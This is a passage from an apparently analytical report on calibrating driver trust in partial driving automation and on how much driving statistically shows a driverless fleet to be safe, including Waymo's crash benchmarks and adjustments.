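A more serious difficulty is that a real car has to estimate its own uncertainty. In the simulator, the heart rate was always right because the experimenters tied it to the visibility they had set. In a real car, the estimate may come from the same sensors and software whose errors it is supposed to predict. If the software does not detect a row of cones, the display may show low uncertainty as the car approaches them.

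Wischnewski and colleagues report that unreliable uncertainty cues led to over-trust in one study. In another, users given false figures for a system's reliability soon ignored them and relied on the results they saw. Users can correct their trust this way when they see many results, but a driver whose car rarely fails could follow a misleading display for years.

How people use such displays over time is also uncertain. Jansen, Colley and colleagues followed 50 people for three days, longer than most such studies, but the participants watched videos of driving and never had to take control.

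### Prompting people whose reliance looks wrong

A display that is always on is easy to ignore. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) instead tried prompting people only when they seemed to rely on a machine too much. Their method compares the machine's chance of success at a task with the person's. If the person hands over a task that she would do better herself, she presumably overestimates the machine or underestimates herself. The software can therefore infer over-trust from her choices, without asking how much she trusts the machine.

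In an online simulation, 116 people used a drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine a picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in bad weather. The researchers designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75% of the time. An indicator on the screen always showed the automatic inspection's current reliability. In some groups, participants received a prompt if they chose the automatic inspection in bad weather at least twice within three checkpoints. Each of these groups saw or heard a different prompt: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a written message that the choice might not be a good idea, or a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes.

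People who received no prompts kept using the automatic inspection in bad weather, even though the indicator showed that it had become unreliable. The prompts changed people's choices, but the evidence that they also improved the inspections is weaker, because only one of the four prompted groups was significantly better than the unprompted group at telling roads with potholes from roads without them.

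*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a study from the University of Western Australia, found that feedback did not make participants' use of automated advice more accurate. Participants managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with the advice. When their trust was inappropriate, some of them received feedback telling them to take their time and check the displayed information carefully.

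The difference may lie in what the prompts told people. The pothole inspectors had two options, so a warning against the automatic inspection amounted to an instruction to inspect by hand. They could make better choices by following it, without changing their opinion of the drone. The Australian participants received feedback urging them to think harder, but had to work out for themselves whether the advice was wrong. The two studies suggest that prompts help when they point to a better choice. They give little reason to think that general reminders to be careful also help.

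The Australian experimenters also varied how transparent the automation was. When it was more transparent, people used its advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work less demanding. Other attempts to explain how a machine works have had mixed results. Wischnewski and colleagues describe one experiment in which explanations helped only with unreliable systems and another in which they helped less as the task became harder. In a third, people who received more information about a model became worse at noticing its mistakes, perhaps because there was too much to take in. A driver has less time to study an explanation than someone reviewing advice on a screen.

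Adaptive prompts also have practical limits. Okamura and Yamada's software waited for a second poor choice before prompting, and a driver approaching a stopped car may not have time to make one. Pred-RC, a later method described in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, takes account of how a cue is likely to affect the person's reliance before showing it. This could avoid some needless cues, but it still depends on knowing how reliable the machine is at that moment. If the machine is known to be worse than the person, the designer has to explain why the software should prompt the person instead of switching the machine off.

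### Software that refuses to engage

An engagement limit stops a system from working outside the conditions its makers have approved. General Motors, for example, restricts Super Cruise, its hands-free partial automation feature, to roads the company has mapped. A driver may still misjudge what the feature can do, but she cannot turn it on when the road is unmapped.

Such a limit can be useful even if it misses some dangerous conditions. In the earlier example, a user who recognised the machine's hard condition half the time had 230 errors per 100,000 trips. Suppose software recognises that condition 80% of the time and never refuses an easy trip. Errors fall to 161, even if the user comes to depend on the software and stops looking for the hard condition herself. If she keeps looking and catches half of what the software misses, they fall to 138.

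Engagement limits work best for conditions that a car can check reliably, such as its location, its speed and the time of day. They are much weaker against temporary hazards. A car can use a map to block the system on certain freeways, but the map may not show a lane that closed an hour ago. Blocking the system on every freeway avoids this problem, but it also prevents drivers from using the system on many roads where it would have worked.

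If a limit switches the automation off in the middle of a trip, control passes to a driver who may be looking at her phone. The software must detect the end of the permitted conditions early enough for her to take over, or the car must stop safely by itself. Preventing the automation from being switched on in the first place is easier, because the driver is already in control.

### Checking that the driver is watching

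Even within its limits, partial automation depends on a driver who is ready to take over, so many cars now monitor the driver. Some detect whether her hands are on the wheel, and others use a camera to follow her head or eyes. If she seems inattentive, the car warns her and may eventually slow down.

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), a system rated "good" must monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position and use several kinds of alert that become more insistent. It must also require the driver to take part in automatic lane changes, and it must not work if the driver unfastens her seat belt. None of the 14 systems met this standard. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work*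 (2024) reports that IIHS rated only one acceptable (Teammate in the Lexus LS), two marginal and 11 poor.

In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Alexandra Mueller, who led the development of the ratings, said that many vehicles did not adequately check whether the driver was watching the road or ready to take control. Many also gave reminders too late or too gently to regain a distracted driver's attention. Autobody News' *IIHS Ratings Expose Driving Automation Flaws* also quotes her as saying that many systems worked with occupants unbelted or with other important safety features switched off. These are failures of basic design, since a car can detect an unfastened seat belt far more easily than an inattentive driver.

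The ratings show which safeguards a car has, not how many crashes they prevent. The test-track experiments give some reason for caution about the benefits, because nearly all the drivers were watching the road just before they reached the obstacle. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at an obstacle but not that she expects the car to brake for it. Monitoring might have helped earlier in the drive, when many of those who crashed had paid less attention. It is also well suited to the phone use and other distractions in the IIHS field trial.

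### Product names and advertising

Drivers form expectations of a system before they get a briefing or see a display. Khastgir and colleagues list advertising and word of mouth as sources of these expectations, and warn that inaccurate marketing can lead people to trust a system too much. Wischnewski and colleagues call trust "unwarranted" when it comes from something that does not affect a machine's reliability, such as its reputation or a human-like appearance. A product's name can also create unwarranted trust.

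Teoh's 2020 survey for IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers what they thought would be safe while using partial automation systems they knew only by name: Autopilot, Driving Assistant Plus, ProPILOT Assist, Super Cruise and Traffic Jam Assist. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for the others. These answers did not reflect what the systems allowed, because General Motors had designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving, while Tesla told Autopilot users to keep their hands on the wheel.

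The word "autopilot" may not explain the whole difference. Tesla's system was already famous, so some people probably based their answers on news reports or videos. The survey also measured what people thought would be safe, and owners may learn from daily use that the system requires their hands on the wheel. The survey is still good evidence that some drivers start with the wrong expectation, which a briefing has to correct.

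In 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and with statements suggesting that the cars could make trips without any action by the person in the driver's seat. Both products only partly automated driving and required constant supervision. Tesla argued that it had told drivers this clearly.

In December 2025, the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the DMV first gave the company time to correct its marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would avoid the suspension.

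The DMV was right not to treat the warnings as enough, because a buyer sees the name repeatedly and may read the warning once, if at all. But the ruling dealt with what Tesla told customers, and changing a name does not make a car better at monitoring its driver. It also may not change what current owners expect, since months of driving without a failure may by now influence them more than the name does.

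### Knowing where the machine is weak

All these remedies depend on somebody knowing where the machine is weak. The writer of a briefing has to know which conditions to mention, and an engineer where to set an engagement limit. An uncertainty display works only if the estimated uncertainty rises before the machine fails. Okamura and Yamada's prompts require knowing the reliability of both the machine and the person well enough to tell which is better. Driver monitoring requires less knowledge from the designer, but only because it leaves the driver to recognise the danger when it appears.

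In the experiments, the researchers had this knowledge because they set the conditions themselves. Khastgir and colleagues chose the hazards that their simulated cars could not handle, Kunze and colleagues linked the heart rate to the fog, and Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability at 50% in bad weather. Their results show what people can do with accurate information, which a carmaker may not have about an unfamiliar road.

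Khastgir and colleagues recognise this problem, saying that makers must find a system's limits through thorough testing before they can explain them to drivers, but they leave the methods to later work. Without that testing, the remedies can make matters worse. A driver who hears that her car struggles in fog and snow may reasonably conclude that it can cope with roadworks, even though nobody has tested it there.

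## How much driving proves competence, and how far does the proof carry to new conditions?

A fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show from its record alone, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is below that of human drivers. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles can be enough to judge the injury rate. In either case, the proof covers only the conditions in which the cars drove and the software they were running. Extending it to a new city, a new kind of road or a new software release requires a further reason to think that the risk is no higher.

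### The rule of three

Suppose that harmful events of some kind occur at a rate *R* per mile, and that every mile carries the same small risk independently of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without an event is (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*Rn*) when *R* is small. To rule out a rate of *R* or more at 95% confidence, *n* must be so large that a fleet with that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without an event:

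e^(−*Rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20)/*R* ≈ 3/*R*.

To rule out a rate of one event in 1,000 miles, a fleet needs to drive 3,000 miles without an event. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The 95% means that a fleet with a rate of *R* or higher would pass the test at most one time in twenty, which is different from a 95% chance that a fleet that has passed is safe. Suppose 90 of 100 fleets have exactly the rate *R* and the other 10 never fail. Four or five of the bad fleets would pass by luck, along with all ten good ones, so nearly a third of the fleets that passed would be bad. How far to trust a clean record therefore depends partly on how much reason there was to think the fleet was safe before the driving started.

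### Deaths and injuries

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

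The current figure is almost the same. The federal road-safety agency's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (NHTSA, 2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 272 million miles. In 1994, when the rate was 1.73, about 173 million would have been enough. As human driving gets safer, a machine has to drive farther to show it is as safe.

Waymo's fleet reached 200 million rider-only miles in February 2026, according to company figures cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). That would have been too few miles for the test even with no deaths.

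The 272 million miles are also a minimum, since one death along the way raises the requirement to about 431 million. A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail a test that allows no deaths. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death, and at a tenth of the human rate the chance would be 74%.

Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances for deaths, injuries and crashes of all kinds. They used 95% confidence for every figure and, for the last row, also assumed an 80% chance that a fleet that really is 20% better will pass.

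| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if it has no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

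Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that a fleet causes fewer of them takes about a seventieth of the driving. If the fleet caused no injuries, 3.9 million miles would be enough. Jang estimates that Waymo drove 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, or roughly 10 million a month, and at that pace a fleet would cover 3.9 million miles in less than two weeks. A real fleet will cause some injuries and so need more driving, but one with 80% fewer injuries than human drivers has about an 87% chance of proving itself better within 8.2 million miles, which is less than a month at the same pace. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths would need 572 million miles for the same chance of proving itself better on deaths.

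A machine's injury record can stand in for its record on deaths if its crashes have about the same mix of severity as people's crashes. But suppose a machine avoids nearly all low-speed collisions and, very occasionally, fails to detect a stopped truck on a freeway. It would have few injuries per mile, but an unusually large share of its crashes would kill someone. Its injury record would look excellent long before anyone could tell that its death rate was poor.

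### A separate count for each condition

The rule of three assumes that every mile carries the same risk. When Kalra and Paddock's report came out, a member of a system safety mailing list remarked that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this would work only if the cars drove "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

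If the conditions differ in risk, the miles have to be counted separately for each. A fleet that spends 1% of its miles near freeway roadworks has driven only 2 million miles there after 200 million in all. If nobody was injured in those miles, the fleet has shown only that its injury rate near roadworks is below 150 per 100 million miles, about twice the human average. The limit for deaths is also 150, which is 136 times the human average. In general, if a condition accounts for a share *s* of the miles, the fleet has to drive 3/(*sR*) miles in total, with no events in that condition, to show that its rate there is below *R*. This fleet would need about 27 billion miles to show that it kills no more often near roadworks than people do on average.

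The average human injury rate may be the wrong comparison for driving near roadworks, because people probably drive worse there too. If they injured others three times as often there as elsewhere, the fleet would need only 1.3 million miles near roadworks without an injury, which would take 130 million miles of driving in total. That is still a lot of driving, and the comparison requires a measured human injury rate near roadworks.

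Showing that a machine is bad at something takes much less driving than showing that it is good. At the average human rate, 100,000 miles would produce 0.08 injuries, so three injuries in that distance would be strong evidence against the machine. Lesser failures, such as driving into a closed lane, happen more often than injuries, so they give evidence sooner. A regulator can therefore be right to act on a handful of incidents near roadworks even though the fleet has driven well for hundreds of millions of miles elsewhere.

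It is hard to decide how finely to divide the conditions, because each added detail makes the miles within a category more alike but leaves fewer of them. Four distinctions (day or night, wet or dry, city or freeway, roadworks or none) make 16 categories, and the one for wet nights at freeway roadworks might contain almost no driving. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate chance of failure for each situation and updating it as evidence comes in. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an example of a very fine division: a junction with traffic lights on a dry day in a city, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software.

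The records also need to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can either intervene needlessly or allow a dangerous manoeuvre. In their made-up example, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two failures of each kind. If the log recorded only "four failures", a regulator couldn't tell whether the car had braked needlessly four times or missed four hazards. They found that claims based on such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

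### Starting from what is already known

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out anything known about the car before it drove. In practice, a company has already tested the parts, checked the design and run simulations, and a Bayesian calculation can include this evidence. The assessor starts with a "prior", a description of how likely each possible failure rate is, and revises it using the driving results.

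The difficulty is choosing the prior. When the driving has produced few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who chooses one for mathematical convenience may build in beliefs that she could not defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a limited belief that she can justify, and the method uses whichever prior compatible with that belief gives the most pessimistic answer.

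In their main example, an assessor is 90% confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and says almost nothing about the other 10%. The most pessimistic way to fill in the gap is to suppose that, if the cars miss this goal, their death rate is just above the human rate. Such cars are bad enough to fail the requirement, yet as hard as possible to catch by driving them. The assessor therefore begins with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the cars, and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. Miles without a death gradually raise the odds. If *θ* is her starting confidence that the cars meet a goal *g*, and *R* is the human rate, the distance she needs is

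*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*R* − *g*).

An assessor who starts out 95% confident that the cars meet the goal needs no driving, and one who starts at 90% needs 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Starting at 50% raises the requirement to 273 million miles, about the same as in the classical calculation, and starting at 10% raises it to 476 million.

As that last case shows, the saving comes from having much of the final confidence before the cars set off. The method doesn't make the miles more informative. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later post to the same mailing list, one of the researchers acknowledged that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

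Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from a simple safety monitor, separate from the machine-learning software, that engineers can verify by established methods. Even so, 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is hard to justify with evidence gathered before any road driving. If the goal were only to be twice as safe as human drivers, 90% prior confidence in meeting it would still require 137 million miles of driving.

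The conservative method also requires much more driving once people have died. After 43 deaths, showing a death rate 20% lower than the human one takes about 5 billion miles with Kalra and Paddock's approach and 79 billion with the conservative method. The assessor said that the cars were probably at least 100 times safer. In the worst case the method considers, this means that they are almost perfect, which is very hard to reconcile with 43 deaths. Zhao and colleagues defend this caution as being in the interest of public safety. However, much of the gap arises because the assessor said so little about her beliefs, and she could narrow it by defending a more detailed belief.

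### From safe miles to more miles

A company deciding whether to add cars next month can't wait for even 69 million miles of driving. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask the more modest question of how much further a fleet can drive, after a period without mishaps, before the chance of one exceeds an acceptable limit.

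In their simplest version, Bishop and colleagues start with the probability that the self-driving system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. A system without such a fault will never cause a mishap. If there is a fault, the most worrying kind is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. A fault that occurs on every other trip would already have been noticed, and one that occurs once in a thousand years adds little risk over the next month. By assuming the worst fault of this kind, they express how much further driving is permissible as a multiple of the driving so far.

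| Confidence at the start that there is no dangerous fault | Further driving with 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 7% | 4% of the distance so far |
| 50% | 20% of the distance so far |
| 82% | The same distance again |
| 92% | 5 times the distance so far |

An assessor who began with 50% confidence and has seen a million miles without a mishap can therefore be 95% confident about the next 200,000 miles. Even a sceptic who began with 7% confidence can justify a further 40,000 miles. Neither could claim the cars are safer than human drivers.

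The argument supports deploying a system in steps. In one example, a company is 80% confident at the start and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap in each test period, so it can drive three times as far as it already has. It runs one car for a month, three cars in the second month and nine in the third. By then it has 13 car-months without a mishap, enough to justify another 39, so the nine cars can continue for a little over four months.

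Suppose the cars have a fault that causes a mishap once in a million miles, and each car drives 6,000 miles a month. Ten cars would have one mishap in about 17 months. A thousand cars would have six a month, and the company could easily have several more while it investigated the first. Growing the fleet in steps exposes fewer people while the fault is still unknown.

A growing fleet also takes less time to drive the miles that its past driving justifies. If a year's driving justifies five more years for a fleet of fixed size, it justifies only about a year and a half for a fleet that adds cars at a constant rate.

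All this assumes that the risk on the next trip is the same as on the trips so far. Bishop and colleagues accept that this is certain only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Safe driving in summer is a poor guide to safety in winter, and a single test car cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will operate. The argument therefore applies when a company puts more cars on the same streets with the same software. If the company moves the cars onto freeways, it has no past freeway driving to extrapolate from and needs some other reason to think the risk there is no higher.

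The first step has the same problem because no driving precedes it. Its safety depends entirely on prior evidence or on a person at the wheel who can intervene. Bishop and colleagues also don't expect anyone to be very confident that a complex driverless car has no dangerous faults, so they assume only that its rate of mishaps is probably very low. This is enough for an early period of testing. But even a good fleet will eventually have a mishap. A fleet that meets a target of one mishap per 100 million miles has about a 10% chance of having its first within 10 million miles. In the basic version of the argument, a single mishap destroys the confidence, so after the early stages a regulator needs methods that account for failures as well as miles.

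### Carrying a record to a new city

Zhao and colleagues extended their method to a move from one city to another. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city, enough to satisfy the assessor who started at 90%. How much more they must drive in the second city depends on how confident she is that it is no more dangerous for them than the first. If she is certain, they need no more. If she is 99% confident, they need about 19 million more miles, and if she is 80% confident, about 170 million.

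80% confidence leads to 170 million miles, compared with only 69 million for a direct assessment of the first city, because the assessor had a strong belief about the cars' safety in the first city and has only a weaker, indirect one about the second. More driving in the first city may confirm that the cars are superb there, but it won't remove the 20% chance that they are worse in the second. In the model, an extraordinarily good record in the first city eventually makes matters worse, because the better the cars look there, the more likely it becomes that the second city is harder.

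This approach needs one judgement about whether the new city is harder to drive in. Jang's method instead estimates from the data how much cities differ. Jang writes for insurers, who must price insurance for a driverless fleet in a city where it has hardly driven. The work is a single-author preprint, and its main results are based on data from four metropolitan areas.

Insurers have long dealt with sparse records by giving each one a credibility weight, *Z*, between 0 and 1. They give the city's own record the weight *Z* and the average of all cities the weight 1 − *Z*. In Jang's simplest model the weight is

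*Z* = *nt*² / (*nt*² + 1),

where *n* is the number of events seen in the city and *t* measures how widely risk varies between cities. The formula compares two sources of uncertainty. A rate based on *n* events has a relative variance of about 1/*n* from chance alone, while the true rates of different cities vary by *t*². If cities are nearly alike, the average is a good guide to each of them. If they differ widely, even a short local record tells more than the average does.

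If *t* = 0.5, a typical city's risk is within a factor of about 1.6 of the middle city's. After four events, *nt*² is 1 and *Z* is 0.5, so the city's own record and the average count equally. After 40 events, *nt*² is 10 and *Z* is 0.91. The model blends rates on a logarithmic scale, so if the average is 4 crashes per million miles and the city's own rate is 8, the estimate is 5.7 after four crashes and 7.5 after 40.

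Because *n* counts events, a city can have a credible record for minor crashes but almost none for deaths. With *t* still at 0.5, a single death gives a weight of only 0.2. The formula also fails for a city with no events, giving it a weight of zero however far the cars have driven there. A long drive without a crash is evidence, as the rule of three shows, and Jang's full model accounts for it.

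For Waymo's four areas, Jang reports weights of 0.12 for Austin, 0.32 for Los Angeles, 0.39 for San Francisco and 0.46 for Phoenix. Each area had between 74 and 254 crashes, so the formula would give much higher weights, of about 0.95 or more at *t* = 0.5. Jang calculated the reported weights with an older method, which estimates from the data how much crash rates vary within each city between software versions and between quarters. The formula accounts only for chance variation around a constant rate. If a city's rate has varied, its crash total is a less reliable guide to future crashes.

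In Austin the method gives only 12% of the weight to the city's own record. That record shows 10.2 reported crashes per million miles, against an average of 5.6, and the blended estimate is 6.1. This weighting may be sensible for an insurer, whose errors in different cities partly cancel out. A regulator responsible for Austin should be more reluctant to give a bad local record so little weight, since 74 crashes where the average predicts about 41 are hard to explain by chance. However, the mileage figure could be wrong. Jang had to estimate each area's recent miles from its share of all miles since the service began. In a city where most of the driving was recent, this would underestimate the miles and make the crash rate look too high.

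### Which cities are alike?

Averaging over all cities assumes that Boston is as similar to Phoenix as it is to San Francisco. Jang tried to improve on this with a learned measure of similarity. The method divides seven cities into 5,239 small cells and describes each by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past crashes by human drivers. A neural network then learns to place cells close together if people crash at similar rates in them. On a scale where 1 means identical, Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, and Austin and Phoenix score 0.91. When a fleet enters Boston, the model mostly uses the fleet's record in San Francisco.

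The idea is attractive but has not yet been shown to work. Jang predicted each of the four areas from the other three. Using a single rate for all areas did very badly, and allowing each its own rate did far better, but the learned measure did slightly worse than treating all areas as equally alike. Jang attributes this to the small number of areas and calculates that about twelve would be enough to reveal the measure's advantage over a simpler one. That calculation uses simulated cities in which the learned measure is correct by design, so it estimates how much data a test would need but gives no evidence that the measure would pass. Waymo now operates in more than twelve metropolitan areas, and publishing the mileage for each could make a real test possible.

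Jang's forecasts for new cities also need care. They are 0.7 crashes per million miles for Miami, 1.0 for Denver and 1.2 for Boston, although none of the four existing areas had fewer than 2.9. The forecasts are probably so low because the formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version running in nearly all the recorded crashes multiplies the rate by about six. The ranges around the forecasts are also very wide. Miami's runs from 0.05 to 11.3, so its forecast is of little use before the cars have driven there.

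A deeper limit is that the network learned what makes places similar for human drivers. Jang acknowledges that it may miss hazards specific to machines, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. Two cities could have very similar junctions and human crash rates but mark closed lanes differently.

### When the software changes

A new software release raises the same problem as a new city, because the old record describes software that is no longer in use. Jang treats each release as an abrupt change in the risk being insured. Zhao and colleagues use the same equations for a new version as for a new city. By those equations, an assessor who is 99% confident that an update does no harm should still want about 19 million more miles without a death.

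Small doubts about each software update add up. If a company issues ten updates and each has an independent 99% chance of doing no harm, the chance that all ten are harmless is about 90%. A driving record that spans ten releases is therefore weaker evidence about the latest release than its length suggests.

Frequent releases also make some claims impossible to prove by driving alone. At 10.5 million miles a month, a fleet needs about 26 months to cover 272 million miles. If it received a new release every two months, each version would drive about 21 million miles, enough to judge injuries overall but far too few to judge deaths. If 1% of those miles were near freeway roadworks, each version would drive about 210,000 miles there, too few to judge even injuries.

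A company that learns that its cars enter closed lanes should fix the fault, even though changing the software makes the old driving record less informative. Bishop and colleagues point out that if the company can show the update is no worse than the version it replaces, an assessor may count the old miles as if the new version had driven them, and any error will make the new version look less safe than it is. They also warn that repairs to machine-learning systems cannot be relied on to reduce risk and may only make it fluctuate.

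The comparison has to be made condition by condition, because an update can lower the overall crash rate and still make the car worse near roadworks. Marvin's update similarly moved its errors to objects the workers had stopped checking. The public data are too coarse to show this. In the crash reports Jang used, about 99% of records carry the same version label, although a company may change its software many times under one label.

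### What simulation and scenario tests add

Because road miles are scarce and soon out of date, companies also produce hard conditions artificially. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles counted as real ones, Waymo would already have driven 36 times the distance needed for Kalra and Paddock's fatality test.

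Scenario tests can produce evidence about rare conditions efficiently. Suppose a car handles 10,000 simulated lane closures without a failure. By the rule of three, its chance of failing at a closure is below 3 in 10,000. If it meets one closure every 1,000 miles, its failure rate at closures is below 3 per 10 million miles. To show the same on the road, it would have to drive 10 million miles without failing at a closure.

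This result depends on three things that simulation alone cannot establish. The simulated cones, lighting and traffic must resemble real ones closely enough that the car fails in the same places. The closures must vary as real ones do, since 10,000 copies of the same closure are little better than one. And someone must measure how often the cars meet closures in real driving. According to Salako and Muhammad, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) calls for firmer rules on all this, including when to stop testing, how much risk remains afterwards and what one may claim about a simulator's realism.

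Engineers can also use simulation to learn more from road tests. When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. Engineers can replay the recorded scene without the takeover and estimate whether the car would have crashed, though the estimate depends on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. After a software change, they can run the old and new versions through exactly the same scenes. If only the new version fails, that is good evidence of a fault, even if the simulator is too crude to estimate how often the fault would cause harm on the road.

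In the Bayesian calculations, such tests can justify starting with more confidence in the system, or with more confidence that it will do no worse after an update or in a new city, which reduces the driving still needed. How much confidence they justify depends on how well the simulator has predicted what happened on real roads. A company can check this where its cars have driven a lot, but near freeway roadworks, where it most needs the simulator, it has the fewest real miles to check the predictions against.

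## What does the crash record of driverless cars show, and for which conditions?

On the city streets where Waymo operates, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Researchers from outside the company reached the same conclusion by a different method. The evidence on deaths is still limited, and Waymo has published no separate crash rate for freeways or roadworks. The public data aren't enough to work out a crash rate for most other companies.

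### Three serious crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its online safety hub, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Both figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

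The 95% reduction means 55 fewer serious crashes than the roughly 58 human drivers would have had, so Waymo's cars had three, one in Phoenix and two in the Bay Area. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right. The result for all injuries is more certain because it is based on about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024.

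Waymo counts one of its crashes as serious only if it reported a serious or fatal injury to NHTSA and a police report describes the injury as incapacitating or fatal. For human drivers, the police report alone is enough. A crash with an injury that Waymo reported as moderate and the police recorded as incapacitating would therefore be left out of Waymo's count, though it would be included if a human had been driving. Waymo also classes a case as unknown until it obtains the police report. Three more serious Waymo crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. But some serious crashes by human drivers may never be reported to the police, and Waymo does not correct for those.

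Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers for the period to December 2025, and 94% fewer for the period to March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Both figures are consistent with a total of three serious crashes, so the cars seem to have had no more in the first half of 2026, when they drove about 100 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. The reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82%.

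### Building the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of how far people drive. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets (roads other than freeways) in the counties where it operates.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make the fleet look almost 80% worse compared with human drivers than it is.

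Police records also miss many crashes. Federal researchers estimate that drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes, whereas Waymo must report every crash in which anyone claims to have been hurt. Waymo therefore raises its estimate of the rate of injury crashes among human drivers by nearly half to account for unreported crashes. It acknowledges that this national estimate of underreporting may not fit the cities where it operates.

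The last adjustment is for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. A taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of five, which is what people would average with that mix of driving. Waymo makes this calculation for cells of about half a square mile. Introducing the method in October 2024 raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes (Waymo, 2025).

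These two adjustments make the cars look better, but they cannot explain most of the difference. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Without the reweighting, it would be about 77%, assuming the reweighting still has as large an effect as it did in 2024. Without either, it would be about 66%.

The benchmark accounts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for this because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Its cities also don't get much snow, so the record is no evidence of how the cars would perform in a Boston winter.

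### Are freeway miles in the total?

Waymo leaves freeways out of the human benchmark. It says on its hub that it has driven few freeway miles so far and will report them separately once there are enough for a statistical comparison. It does not say whether the 271.3 million miles or the crash counts already include some freeway driving.

If the driverless miles include some freeway driving, the comparison is unfair to human drivers, because freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The effect is probably small. Even if a tenth of the miles were on freeways and the cars had no crashes there, the reduction in injury crashes on surface streets would be 80%.

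The lack of a separate result for freeways matters more. When California barred the cars from its freeways in November 2026, Waymo could not use the 95% figure in its defense, because that figure compares its cars with people driving on roads other than freeways.

### A count without company authors

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* covered the first 7.1 million miles and reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* repeated the comparison after 56.7 million miles for eleven types of crash. Waymo also publishes the data behind its hub, so anyone can check the calculations, but peer reviewers and outside analysts still depend on what the company chose to measure.

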